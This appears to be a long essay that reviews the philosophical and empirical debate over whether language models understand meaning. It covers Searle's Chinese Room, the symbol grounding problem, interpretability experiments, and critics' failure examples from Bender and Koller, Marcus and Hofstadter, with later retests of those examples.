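In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) responded to claims about programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but people who are asked answer no. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they contained a "script" of what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers concluded that such programs literally understood the stories, a view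 Searle called strong AI. He had no objection to weak AI, which uses computers only as tools for studying the mind.

Searle then imagined doing the computer's job himself. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English that tell him which symbols to send back, going only by their shapes. He does not know that the batches are a script, a story and some questions, or that he is sending back answers. In time his answers become as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories, and from outside the two sets of answers look equally good, but he understands only the English ones. The argument goes roughly as follows:

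1. According to strong AI, running the right program is enough for understanding Chinese.
2. A person who knows no Chinese could run any such program by hand.
3. That person would still not understand Chinese.
4. So running the program is not enough for understanding.
5. A computer that runs the program has nothing relevant that the person lacks.
6. So no computer understands Chinese just because it runs a program.

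The person lacks *intentionality*, the philosophers' word for being about something. For Searle, the English word "hamburger" is about hamburgers, while the Chinese word is only a squiggle. He concluded that a computer's symbols have syntax (rules for combining them) but no semantics (meaning), and that any meaning we find in them comes from the people who write and use the program. He wrote that a computer's understanding is not partial but "zero".

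John Searle believed that machines can think, because he considered people to be machines that think. He also believed that somebody might build another one out of different materials. But he argued that it would need causal powers equal to the brain's, and that no program could supply those by itself.

### Three replies and his answers

The *systems reply* is that the man is only one part of a larger system, which includes the rulebook and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Some defenders respond that he would contain two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle objected that the Chinese subsystem knows only that "squoggle squoggle" comes after "squiggle squiggle".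 He argued that the only reason to credit it with understanding is that it gives good answers, and whether good answers are enough is the point in dispute. By that standard, he added, his stomach might understand something too, since one can describe digestion as information processing.

Searle was right that good answers do not prove that the system understands, but his own proof that it doesn't has a gap. A computer can simulate a second computer that opens files the first one's software cannot read, even though the second is only part of what the first is doing. In the same way, a man might contain a system that understands something he does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a thought experiment in which the philosopher David Cole's neurons are each conscious and think only in Chinese. The neurons would find it implausible that together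 they produced someone who understood English, even though Cole does understand it.

The size of the task also makes the intuition in step 3 hard to trust. LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models that have passed a Turing test, uses each of its 405 billion connection strengths roughly once for every word or part of a word it produces. Someone doing one multiplication per second without sleeping would need about 13,000 years to produce a single word or part of a word. Nobody has experience of anything like this on which to base an intuition, though Searle could say that speed makes no difference in principle.

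The *robot reply* is to put the computer inside a robot that sees through a camera and moves about. Searle pointed out that anyone who makes this reply already concedes that symbols alone are not enough. He then imagined himself inside the robot's head. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this and is still only following rules about shapes.

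The *brain simulator reply* imagines a program that copies every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker. On this view, if we deny that the program understands Chinese, we must also deny that the speaker does. Searle replaced the program with a man who opens and closes valves in a huge set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The right answers come out, but neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He concluded that the simulation copies the pattern of the firings but leaves out the brain's power to produce intentional states. He thought that whether other materials might have this power was an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis needs chlorophyll. But chemists can identify and measure what photosynthesis produces, while Searle gave no comparable way to find out whether a machine has this power.

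### Why no performance could refute him

Searle's argument assumes from the start that the program performs perfectly. When GPT-4.5 convinced most interrogators that it was human, it did what he had granted an imaginary program decades earlier. He even agreed that if a robot behaved like a person, it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to believe that it had a mind, as long as we knew nothing more about it. But he thought we would drop that belief once we learned that a formal program explained its behaviour. A machine's performance can't count for or against his argument, so the in-principle claim scores "undecided".

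Armstrong and colleagues trace the dispute to a few assumptions, chiefly that the room keeps everything that matters about a program, and that our intuitions about the room are a good guide to programs. People who don't share those intuitions have little reason to accept the conclusion. So, as with Lucas's argument, they drew their predictions from the surrounding intuitions:

| Prediction | Their score in 2014 | Score now |
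|---|---|---|
| Philosophical progress on the gap between syntax and meaning may help people design better AI | Correct | Undecided |
| Advocates of symbolic AI wrongly credit simple programs with understanding, and their approach will not succeed | Correct | Upheld |
| Other things being equal, a project that uses brain-like components is more likely to succeed than one that copies what the mind does | Too early to judge | Undecided, though events have favoured the other side |

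Their evidence for the first two predictions was that the field had moved away from symbolic AI. This supports the second prediction well, because SHRDLU's label "red" did not give it a concept of red that it could use outside its simulated world of blocks. It does little to support the first, since engineers moved to neural networks because those worked better, and it is hard to point to a philosophical discovery that helped them. The first prediction was also very hard to get wrong, because it was only that something "may help".

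Armstrong and colleagues explained the third prediction by imagining two teams racing to pass the Turing test, one programming ordinary computers and the other building machines from brain-like parts. The programmers have since won. Neural networks borrow some ideas from the brain, but they are programs, so they belong with the simulations that Searle rejected. The race was unequal, though, because far more money and effort went into digital computers.

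Most philosophers side with Searle about the room itself. Of the roughly 1,030 who answered a question about it in the PhilPapers survey of autumn 2020, 67% accepted or leaned towards the view that the room doesn't understand, 18% that it does, and 15% gave another answer. The survey took place two years before ChatGPT appeared, and only 23% of the philosophers invited completed it. The result also doesn't show that a majority accepts Searle's conclusion, since someone can deny that this room understands Chinese without ruling out that another program could. In the same survey, 39% accepted that some future AI systems will be conscious and 27% rejected it. A follower of Searle could be in either group, because Searle allowed that machines that were more than programs might think.

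### Harnad's dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad turned Searle's argument into a question researchers could work on: how can the symbols in a machine have meaning for the machine itself, and not just for the people who interpret them? Harnad thought that the symbols in a symbolic program, like the words in a book, mean something only because people understand them.

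Harnad asked readers to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each word you look up leads only to more symbols, which he called a merry-go-round. If Chinese is your second language, the task is very hard but perhaps not hopeless. People have deciphered ancient scripts in a similar way, but they already knew another language and a good deal about the world. Harnad thought it would be impossible to learn Chinese this way as a first language, and a purely symbolic program is closer to that position.

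Harnad also proposed a solution, which had three layers:

1. *Iconic representations* are internal copies of what reaches the senses, such as the shapes that horses cast on the retina. They allow a system to judge how alike two horses look.
2. *Categorical representations* keep only the features that distinguish horses from everything a system might confuse with them. They allow it to call a horse a "horse".
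3. *Symbolic representations* combine names that the system has already connected to the world. A system that can recognise horses and stripes can learn that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and then recognise its first zebra.

Harnad thought neural networks were a natural choice for learning the features in the second layer. In 1990, he had named a problem and suggested how a machine might overcome it, which was not a dismissal. But he warned that attaching a camera to a finished symbolic program would not be enough, because connecting symbols to the world "in the right way" was nearly the whole problem of explaining thought.

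### Unsolved, solved, or not a problem

Taddeo and Floridi (2005), in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, reviewed eight solutions proposed in the fifteen years after Harnad's paper and found that none worked. They accept a solution only if it meets their "zero semantical commitment condition", under which a machine may begin with senses, memory and the ability to compute, but not with any meanings, and nobody may supply it with meanings later. Critics can object that this is too strict, because it isn't clear that humans would meet the condition. Harnad allowed that some of our feature detectors are innate, and children learn most of their words from people who already know what they mean. Taddeo and Floridi later offered their own solution, and another philosopher argued that it failed their condition too.

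By contrast, the roboticist Luc Steels declared the problem solved in *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?* (2008). He called a symbol grounded if the system had a working method for deciding which things the symbol applied to. The robot Shakey met that definition in the early 1970s, when it could find a big pyramid in the next room on command. But its designers had worked out what "big" and "pyramid" should mean and programmed the answers in. Steels thought training a robot on labelled examples was not enough either, because people still choose the examples and supply the words. He would call the problem solved only when machines made their own connections between symbols and the world.

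Steels's evidence was a guessing game about colours. Two artificial agents look at the same few colour samples. One chooses a sample, finds or creates a category that distinguishes it from the rest, and says its word for that category, inventing one if necessary. The other guesses which sample was meant. If the guess is wrong, the guesser learns the right answer, and both agents adjust their words and categories. Nobody gives the agents a vocabulary, but over many games a population of them comes to share one. He took their rising success at the game as an objective test that the problem had been solved.

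Searle would deny that success in the game, or any other performance, shows that the agents' symbols mean anything, because a man in a room could carry out an agent's program without understanding it. Others think the game covers only a small part of language. Cangelosi, in *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem*, argues that most of the remaining work lies in getting from labels for things to relationships between symbols, as in Harnad's zebra example. *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015), a survey of robots that develop their own symbols, calls the whole problem "ill-posed", arguing that it wrongly assumes the mind is a ready-made symbol system. Steels's verdict scores "mixed" because the agents met his requirement, but that requirement leaves out what Searle was asking about.

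One reason for the stalemate is that the traditional problem is posed in a way that almost rules out a solution. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) describes it as the problem of how a system can acquire meaning given that its central part only shuffles symbols. Anyone who accepts Searle's argument already believes that adding cameras, microphones or more symbols won't help, and so rejects every engineering proposal before it has been tested.

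Reto Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, argues that language models do not have the problem in the first place. He separates an engineering problem, which would show up as something a system can't do, from a philosophical one, which would disappear if theorists changed how they thought. The philosophical problem arises, he says, only on one of two assumptions:

- The system thinks in an inner language of symbols, as the philosopher Jerry Fodor believed people do. Language models are neural networks, and Gubelmann sees no good reason to suppose that they contain such a language.
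- Words get their meaning by corresponding to things. Gubelmann prefers the view that they get it from a community's rules for using them. "This is a dog" has a meaning because English speakers treat some uses of it as correct and others as mistakes. Those rules leave patterns in text, and a model can learn them from there.

His opponents have an answer to each of these points. A model's internal states may need connecting to the world whether or not they are symbols. Those who think meaning requires contact with things will say that a model has learned the rules for talking about dogs without learning what dogs are. Gubelmann replies that models keep succeeding at language tasks that should be beyond them if the correspondence view is right. This is good evidence against Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who predicted in 2020 that a system trained only on text would fail at some of those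 tasks, but not against people like Searle, who predicted no such failures.

He also acknowledges that he would need to reconsider his argument if researchers found decisive reasons to believe that models use an inner language. In 2024 he could point to their poor record at systematic deduction as evidence that they don't. That evidence has quickly weakened, now that Claude has written a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, although a long deduction doesn't prove that a model uses an inner language.

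Harnad still thinks the problem applies. In *Language writ large* (2025), he wrote of ChatGPT, "It is not true that it understands." He added that nobody understands how it does what it does, and that its abilities had surprised everyone, including him. In his view, a language model has only indirect grounding. People can learn what a zebra is from a description, but only because they have connected some of the words in it to the world through their own senses. A model has no such words to start from, so its use of language depends on connections that people made.

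Harnad's standard is a robot that could do everything a person can, physically as well as verbally. He thinks such a robot would escape Searle's argument because Searle could carry out a chatbot's program by hand, but could not reproduce physical processes like seeing and moving by following rules on paper. Searle would presumably reply that he only needs to take over the robot's computer. Philosophers who accept indirect grounding see no reason why the system must have its own contact with the world, as Harnad requires.

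### How text might connect a model to the world

The most detailed argument for indirect grounding comes from Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, which they revised in 2025. Language models turn each word or part of a word into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and do their calculations on those. The numbers could be as empty as Searle's squiggles, so the old question comes back in a new form. Coelho Mollo and Millière found that people use "grounding" for at least five different things:

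| Kind of grounding | What it connects |
|---|---|
| Referential | An internal state and the thing it represents |
| Sensorimotor | A word and the perceptions and movements that go with it |
| Relational | A word and other words |
| Communicative | The speakers in a conversation, who need shared assumptions |
| Epistemic | A statement and a store of facts that supports it |

"The Vector Grounding Problem" argues that Harnad's problem is about referential grounding, and that much of the disagreement comes from confusing this with other kinds of grounding, especially sensorimotor grounding. The paper also separates meaning from understanding. It argues that a state inside a model could be about dogs without the model having a mind or understanding anything.

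Their account borrows from standard theories of how states in an animal's brain come to represent things. Coelho Mollo and Millière require two conditions. The state must carry information about something in the world, however long the chain of causes between them. And evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because it carries that information. (One of the three members of Armstrong's team had made a similar suggestion in 2014, that people too are purely syntactic beings whose mental symbols evolution has matched to the world.)

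Language models meet the first condition fairly easily. People write about rain partly because it rains, so text carries information about rain. We rely on chains like this whenever we read about quarks or ancient cities. For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Suppose a model has an internal state that tracks which mushrooms are poisonous. If training rewards accurate answers, the state survives because it helps the model get the facts about mushrooms right, and those facts do not depend on what anyone has written.

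One objection is that the people who rate a model's answers reward whatever they believe, so training may select for agreement with the raters rather than for truth. This objection is weaker when the reward does not depend on opinion, as when a computer runs the model's code or checks its proof. Another objection is that Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions are too easy to meet. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on their own summary, noted that engineers also tune the internal states of a simple industrial controller to guide successful behaviour. That would put their position close to that of McCarthy, who credited thermostats with beliefs. They can accept this more comfortably than he could, because they claim only that a state can be about something.

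If they are right, a body and senses are neither necessary nor sufficient for meaning. A model that processes images may have learned only about patterns of pixels, and a language model that passes commands to a separate robot gains no meaning from the robot's movements. They see more promise in newer robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, where training shapes vision, language and action together. This training keeps internal states because they help the robot act successfully.

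More tentatively, they suggest that predicting text may be enough without any fine-tuning, at least in restricted domains such as board games. Researchers can check part of this suggestion by looking inside a model.

### Looking inside the models

In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared language models' arrangement of colour words to a standard map of how colours look to people, on which similar colours lie close together. The two arrangements matched to a significant degree. The models had picked up some of the ways in which colours resemble one another from text alone.

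Similarities alone can't establish which word goes with which colour, because flipping or turning the whole arrangement keeps every distance the same. A few fixed points would be enough to line it up, and in 2022 Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested whether models could use them. They gave GPT-3 small grids made of typed characters, with examples of what "left" meant, then asked about related words such as "right". They did the same with colour words and the numerical codes that screens use for colours. The largest version of GPT-3 got several words right that it had no examples of, while smaller models struggled.

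The best-known experiment is about the board game Othello, in which players place black and white discs and flip each other's. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on nothing but lists of moves. The lists named squares, such as "E3", and never said that there was a board. The model learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly. Li and colleagues then investigated how it did so:

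1. They recorded the model's internal activity partway through many games.
2. They trained a separate program, called a probe, to work out from that activity whether each square was empty, black or white. On the best layer, it was wrong for fewer than 2% of squares.
3. A probe can find information that the model itself never uses. So they altered the activity to correspond to a board on which one disc had changed colour.
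4. The model's predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board. This worked even for boards that could never arise in a real game.

The last step matters most because it shows that the model used its record of the board to choose moves, as one would expect under Coelho Mollo and Millière's second condition. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the model represents discs most simply as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of whoever is about to move, rather than as black and white, as people would have recorded them. This fits Coelho Mollo and Millière's warning that if models do represent the world, they may divide it up differently from us.

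Othello is an unusually easy case because the list of moves completely determines the board, while no amount of text determines everything about a horse. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked a general language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They found that much the same internal features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages. When they replaced the feature for "small" with one for "hot", the model answered with the word for "cold" in the language of the question. Searle had imagined a Chinese system that was separate from his English and contained only rules about which squiggle follows which, whereas Claude used some of the same features for both languages.

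In 2025, Keyon Vafa and colleagues showed how limited these representations can be. They trained a model on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it became very good at predicting where a planet would go next. They then trained it further to predict the forces on the planets. If it had learned Newton's law of gravity, this should have been easy, but the forces it predicted followed a law that made no physical sense. It seems to have learned rules of thumb that were good enough for its original task. A model can therefore predict something well without representing what causes it, so researchers have to check each case.

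Such experiments count against a common reason for dismissing language models, that they contain only statistics about which words go together. At least some models have internal states that correspond to things the text is about, and those states affect what the models do. But the experiments can't settle whether the states mean anything to the model, because the two sides accept the results but disagree about what meaning requires. Searle could carry out the Othello model's calculations on paper without ever learning that they were about a game. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Turing had already described something similar in 1948, a chess program written out for a human operator who would not need to know how to play chess. Harnad could add that the model has never seen a disc, and Coelho Mollo and Millière would answer that it didn't need to.

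## What happened to the examples meant to show that language models cannot understand?

Searle assumed that his imaginary program gave perfect answers, so a real program's good answers could not count against his argument. Many critics of language models have instead asked an actual model some easy questions, published its silly answers, and offered them as a sign that such systems don't understand language. This was riskier, because anyone could put the same questions to the next model.

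### The octopus and the sum

By 2020 the linguist Emily Bender was tired of arguing on Twitter with people who insisted that language models understand. She told Quanta Magazine (2025) that her fellow linguist Alexander Koller had proposed writing a peer-reviewed paper to "put an end to it", but that the paper didn't end the argument.

Their paper, *Climbing Towards NLU* (2020; the letters stand for natural language understanding), separates form from meaning. Form is whatever one can observe of language, such as ink, sounds or bytes. Meaning is a relation between expressions and what people use them to get across:

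M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents, which usually concern things outside language, such as wanting someone to open a window. M contains the pair (e, i) whenever people can use e to convey i, and understanding someone means working out i from e. Bender and Koller argue that a model can't learn which expressions go with which intents, because its training text contains a huge number of expressions but no intents. In their words, "a system trained only on form has a priori no way to learn meaning".

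Bender and Koller illustrated their argument with a story. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in what they write. One day it cuts off one of the islanders and answers in their place. It handles small talk well. Then the other islander invents a coconut catapult and asks for comments on the design, or writes that an angry bear is chasing her and she has only a couple of sticks. The octopus has never come across coconuts, sticks or bears, so Bender and Koller expected it to give itself away.

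"A priori" means that the claim rests on reasoning, not on experiments. But in two appendices, Bender and Koller also tested GPT-2, a model OpenAI had released in 2019. In Appendix A, it produced no useful advice about the bear. In Appendix B, they had it complete "Three plus five equals" five times, and it never gave the right answer. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model that has only learned to predict text.

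OpenAI had published evidence against this a few weeks before the conference where they presented the paper. GPT-3 had much the same design as GPT-2 but was more than 100 times as large. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on it, tested it on 2,000 random problems of each kind. Sometimes the prompt included a few solved problems and sometimes it didn't, but nobody trained the model any further. These are some of the scores, as *A Survey on GPT-3* (2022) reproduces them:

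| Task | Right, no solved problems in the prompt | Right, with solved problems |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | 77% | 100% |
| Adding three-digit numbers | 34% | 80% |
| Adding four-digit numbers | 4% | 26% |
| Adding five-digit numbers | under 1% | 9% |
| Multiplying two-digit numbers | 20% | 29% |

GPT-3 seems not to have memorised most of the sums. OpenAI searched the training text for the 2,000 three-digit additions and found only 17. The model also made the kind of mistakes people make, such as failing to carry a 1. Still, the accuracy of someone who fully understood addition wouldn't fall from 100% to 9% when the numbers got three digits longer, so in 2020 a critic could reasonably say that the model had learned only part of the method.

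That reply is harder to make about later models. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tested four models that had learned only to predict text, with no training in following instructions or specifically in arithmetic. They got between 98.5% and 100% of simple additions right. These models are about as pure as language models get, so the claim about "any pure LM" is rated "refuted".

### "Illustrative, not diagnostic"

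Julian Michael, then a doctoral student at Bender's university, replied to the paper at length in *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020). He told Quanta Magazine that his reply was a "takedown", though he had let Bender correct a draft. But it also gives Bender and Koller the best defence they have, calling their examples "illustrative, not diagnostic". On his reading, they argued that a system without meaning would fail some sufficiently sensitive test, though they couldn't say exactly which, and not that language models lack meaning *because* the octopus would fail. Bender wrote in the conference chat that the octopus was there to show what was missing from its input, and that whether it could fool anyone wasn't really the point.

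This defence works for the octopus but less well for Appendix B, where Bender and Koller named a particular sum and said that a class of systems couldn't do it.

Michael also doubted that the sum had tested GPT-2's understanding, because GPT-2 had learned to continue web pages, which don't have to be correct. His example was BERT, a Google model of the time that fills in missing words. Its first choice was "bird" for "A robin is a ___" and "robin" for "A robin is not a ___". The second answer doesn't necessarily show that BERT failed to understand "not", because its task was to predict the missing word rather than to say something true, and people rarely write down what a robin isn't. A model could in principle have learned the facts and still not state them if the prompt didn't call for them.

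When GPT-3 came out, the blogger Gwern Branwen tried several of Bender and Koller's prompts on it. GPT-3 got the arithmetic right and, after some further prompting, gave reasonable-sounding advice about the bear. Michael thought this proved little, since the advice was probably loosely reproduced from pages about wildlife. But he asked readers who dismissed such successes to be just as sceptical about the failures in Bender and Koller's appendices.

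Bender and Koller also imagined a model that had learned from all the Java code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work, but had never seen a program run. They said it plainly couldn't work out what a program would output. Someone then pointed out to them that shared code is full of unit tests, short checks in which a programmer writes down what a function should return for a given input. They conceded that a learner could in theory get the meaning of Java from these tests, but said its developers would first have to equip it to recognise and interpret them. Michael replied that the tests are easy to spot, and that predicting the next word of one is, in effect, trying to run the function.

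Sums on the web resemble unit tests, because "3 + 5 = 8" puts a question next to its answer. So a defender of Bender and Koller could say that arithmetic is a special case, where the text contains more than form. But ordinary text also contains directions followed by accounts of arriving, and recipes followed by comments on the results. If all of that counts as more than form, then no real language model has learned from form alone, and the principle doesn't apply to any of them.

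Michael pressed the point with colours. Suppose the octopus has worked out from the messages how every colour word ranks from light to dark, warm to cool and vivid to washed out, but doesn't know what "light", "warm" or "vivid" are. If it swims ashore and somebody shows it those few things, it can then pick out lavender, which nobody has shown it. Michael said it learned what "lavender" means "partly underwater, and partly on land". Bender agreed in the chat that with a toehold outside language one could in principle get "a long ways", although this may have meant less to her than it did to him. The remaining dispute was over how big the toehold has to be. The general claim that meaning can't be learned from form, which is smaller than the claim readers took away, stays "undecided".

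The position got its slogan from Bender's next paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). She wrote it with Timnit Gebru, who then worked on AI ethics at Google, and two colleagues, after Gebru asked her whether anyone had written about the possible harms of ever-larger language models. The paper is mostly about those harms, including the energy that training consumes and the prejudices that models absorb from web text. "Stochastic" means governed by chance, and the parrot is a language model, which the paper describes as stringing words together by probability, without reference to meaning. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, later tweeted that he was a stochastic parrot too, "and so r u". Kalika Bali, a Microsoft researcher who agreed with some of the paper's points, told Quanta Magazine that the whole community had organised itself for and against it.

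The description of language models as "stochastic parrots" is hard to test as a claim about understanding. It doesn't specify what such a model will be unable to do, so it provides no example to check, such as whether a model can complete "Three plus five equals".

### Marcus's list and Alexander's retest

Gary Marcus has always supplied lists of examples. In January 2020 he published *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, which included prompts that GPT-2 had completed badly. In one completion, two trophies on a table plus one more made five. In another, someone who had grown up in Hamburg spoke fluent English. Marcus treated GPT-2 as a test of the philosopher John Locke's view that the mind starts as a blank slate and learns everything from experience, because GPT-2 started with very little built in and had learned from an enormous amount of text. He judged that "so far it has failed"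 and thought it was time to consider investing in different approaches.

Two years later, the blogger Scott Alexander tried the prompts on a newer version of GPT-3. In *My Bet*, Alexander (2022) counted between five and seven correct answers to nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly they were graded. He thought the questions themselves caused some of the remaining failures. For example, the model continued "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish", but Americans don't tell one another that they speak fluent English. When he rephrased the prompt as a question about someone's first language, the model answered "English". He then tried six prompts that GPT-3 had failed in an August 2020 article by Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, and the newer version scored four and a half out of six.

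Alexander saw a cycle here. Someone, usually Marcus, finds trivial tasks that a model can't do and argues that they require true intelligence. Within a year or two a bigger model of the same kind can do them, and the critics find new tasks. This looks like the AI effect, but Alexander didn't treat the improvements as proof of intelligence. An ELIZA improved so that it no longer said "Hello" halfway through a conversation would still have nothing like human intelligence. Marcus might be right that language models lack something essential, but Alexander complained that none of the examples had been about it.

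Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, replied that some of the examples no longer worked but the general problems remained. He argued that the newer models had absorbed more text about how people use words but still had no working model of the world that text describes. OpenAI had never given Davis and him proper access to GPT-3, so they had tested it through an acquaintance's account, and he admitted that about 150 trials could give them only "a pretty good hunch". In a new example he gave, GPT-3 was asked when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again, and it answered that the burial would take a few hours and that a new cow would take nine months to be born.

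Davis noticed a flaw in the retest. Alexander had tried only prompts that the old model got wrong, so he could find improvement but not decline. Suppose a model answers each prompt correctly half the time, at random, and its successor is no better. If you retest only the failures, the successor will get about half of them right, and the score will seem to rise from 0% to 50%. On six such prompts, it would get at least four right about one time in three. Real failures are less random, because some prompts are harder than others, but six prompts is a very small sample.

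So Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, reran the whole set:

| Year | Trials | Success | Failure | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 157 | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| 2022 | 80 | 50% | 40% | 10% |

The critics acknowledged that the bizarre answers had mostly disappeared, but the new version of the model did worse than the old one on some prompts. In one, six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join. The old version had correctly answered that there were seven frogs, but the new one answered five.

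Davis and Marcus had the better method, and a rise of five points on 80 prompts could easily be chance. But they graded harshly. One prompt described a restaurant customer who had soup but no spoon, and they failed an answer because it suggested asking for a spoon, or else a fork. They were also grading a test of their own thesis and knew which model had written each answer. Kurzweil's grading of his own forecasts had the same weakness.

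Both sides offered bets. Alexander bet against a reader called Vitor, who thought that image generators lacked an internal model of the world and would go on muddling scenes with several specified parts, such as a raven with a key in its beak on a woman's shoulder. Within months Alexander claimed victory, but he had to retract the claim when people looked harder at the pictures. He claimed victory again in 2025, when an OpenAI model could draw the scenes. Marcus offered to bet Alexander that he and Davis would find plenty of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day of getting access to GPT-4. Alexander declined. *Douglas Hofstadter*, a page of a wiki about Alexander's blog, quotes his answer that he wouldn't bet on GPT-4 being perfect, "as if anything ever is". Alexander instead forecast with 97% confidence that before 2030 a language model based on deep learning would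 be significantly better than those of 2022, and that Marcus would admit it.

Marcus would very probably have won his bet. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, it acknowledged that the model sometimes made simple reasoning errors. But Alexander was right too. Marcus had predicted that there would always be failures to find, and Alexander that any particular failure would soon go away. The verdict of January 2020 does worse than either forecast. It was a fair description of GPT-2, but as a sign that building bigger systems of the same kind had run its course, it scores "refuted", because GPT-3, a bigger system of the same kind, came out that year.

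### The Golden Gate Bridge in Egypt

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, tried something cleverer. In June 2022 he and his colleague David Bender asked GPT-3 questions that made no sense, and The Economist printed the results. When was the Golden Gate Bridge transported for the second time across Egypt? In October 2016, according to GPT-3. What do fried eggs eat for breakfast? Toast and fruit. Hofstadter called the model "cluelessly clueless", because it had no idea that it had no idea. His diagnosis, which *Douglas Hoftstadter concerned about AI xrisk* quotes, was that there were "no concepts behind the GPT-3 scenes", only a huge amount of absorbed text. He did add that things were changing fast and the future was hard to predict. (One of the questions wasn't even nonsense. He asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, and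 in 2015 a man had walked nearly the whole length of the Channel Tunnel.)

Within days, a user of the forum LessWrong got different answers by telling GPT-3 in the prompt that some questions might be nonsense and that it should answer those with "yo be real". The model then often did so, while still giving ordinary answers to ordinary questions. Apparently it could already tell some nonsense questions from ordinary ones but had not been asked to. Michael had made the same point about GPT-2.

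Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was really separating common questions from unusual ones. He added a third option, "I don't know", and wrote new questions. When he asked whether any Dutch landscape painting is within a mile of a hot dog stand, GPT-3 told him to be real, although the question makes sense. It answered "I don't know" when asked whether someone can put a tomato on top of their driver's licence. It correctly answered that a solar eclipse would be visible in Buffalo on 8 April 2024, but then gave the same answer for 7 April. Davis concluded that it did better than chance on a very small sample, but was "certainly not reliable".

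The new prompt may also have made the task too easy by suggesting that nonsense questions were common. In ordinary text, perhaps one question in 10,000 is nonsense. For a reader to become 80% sure that a given question is nonsense, the evidence in it must raise the odds from 1:9,999 to 4:1, a factor of about 40,000. If the prompt suggests that a third of the questions are nonsense, the odds start at 1:2 and need to rise only by a factor of 8. A crude clue, such as "Obama" and "prime number" appearing in the same sentence, might be enough for that. Raising the odds by a factor of 40,000 probably takes some grasp of what bridges and countries are. So Hofstadter's version was the harder and better test, and the LessWrong version disproved only the claim that the model couldn't tell sense from nonsense at all.

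The argument soon lost its subject. ChatGPT appeared that November and recognised Hofstadter's questions as nonsense without any warning.

Then Hofstadter changed his mind in public. In a podcast interview in June 2023 he said it was traumatic "when some of your most core beliefs about the world start collapsing", and that he expected AI to eclipse human beings soon. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, a forum post with extracts from the interview, notes that his earlier criticisms had been widely cited, and that he had been voicing such fears in private since at least 2014. People who relied on him as a sceptic had therefore heard only part of his view. He kept some of his criticisms. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023) quotes him a few weeks later calling it a "deep mistake" to treat systems that know the world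 only through text as perfectly reliable authorities on it.

### A settled question that split the field

The people who built and studied these systems were no closer to agreement. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that he had set out to show his group that GPT-3 was a party trick. He gave it logic questions he expected it to fail, tried again, and reported that it was much more than that. Bender looked at the same model and saw no reason to change her view.

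In the summer of 2022, Michael and colleagues asked researchers in language processing whether they agreed with about thirty controversial statements. The results cover 327 people who had recently published at least two papers in the field. Of these, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". When the model could also learn from other kinds of data, such as images, 67% agreed.

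The 51% result was almost an even split, even though the statement was mild. It said only that some future model *could* understand language in a non-trivial sense. About half of the specialists didn't accept even that, two years after a paper that was supposed to end the argument and at a time when many on the other side thought GPT-3 had ended it. The 16-point gap between the two answers suggests that about a sixth of the field took Bender and Koller's point seriously enough for a source of information besides text to change their answer, while the rest gave the same answer either way.

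The survey also asked respondents to guess what their colleagues thought. They expected 47% to agree that scaling up current methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% did. Liam Dugan, a doctoral student who read the survey's statements at a conference, told Quanta Magazine that people who believed in scaling had sounded like "nutcases" to him before ChatGPT came out.

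### From puzzles to proofs

By 2025 companies were selling reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. In June of that year six Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested several of them on puzzles that can be made harder one step at a time. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks of different sizes on one of three pegs. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least

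2ⁿ − 1

moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten. The models coped well with small towers, but beyond a certain size their accuracy collapsed to zero. Near that point they also began to write less working, though they had room for more. Giving them the method for solving the puzzle hardly helped. Marcus asked in a headline whether this was a knockout blow for language models, though he granted that plenty of people make mistakes with eight disks too.

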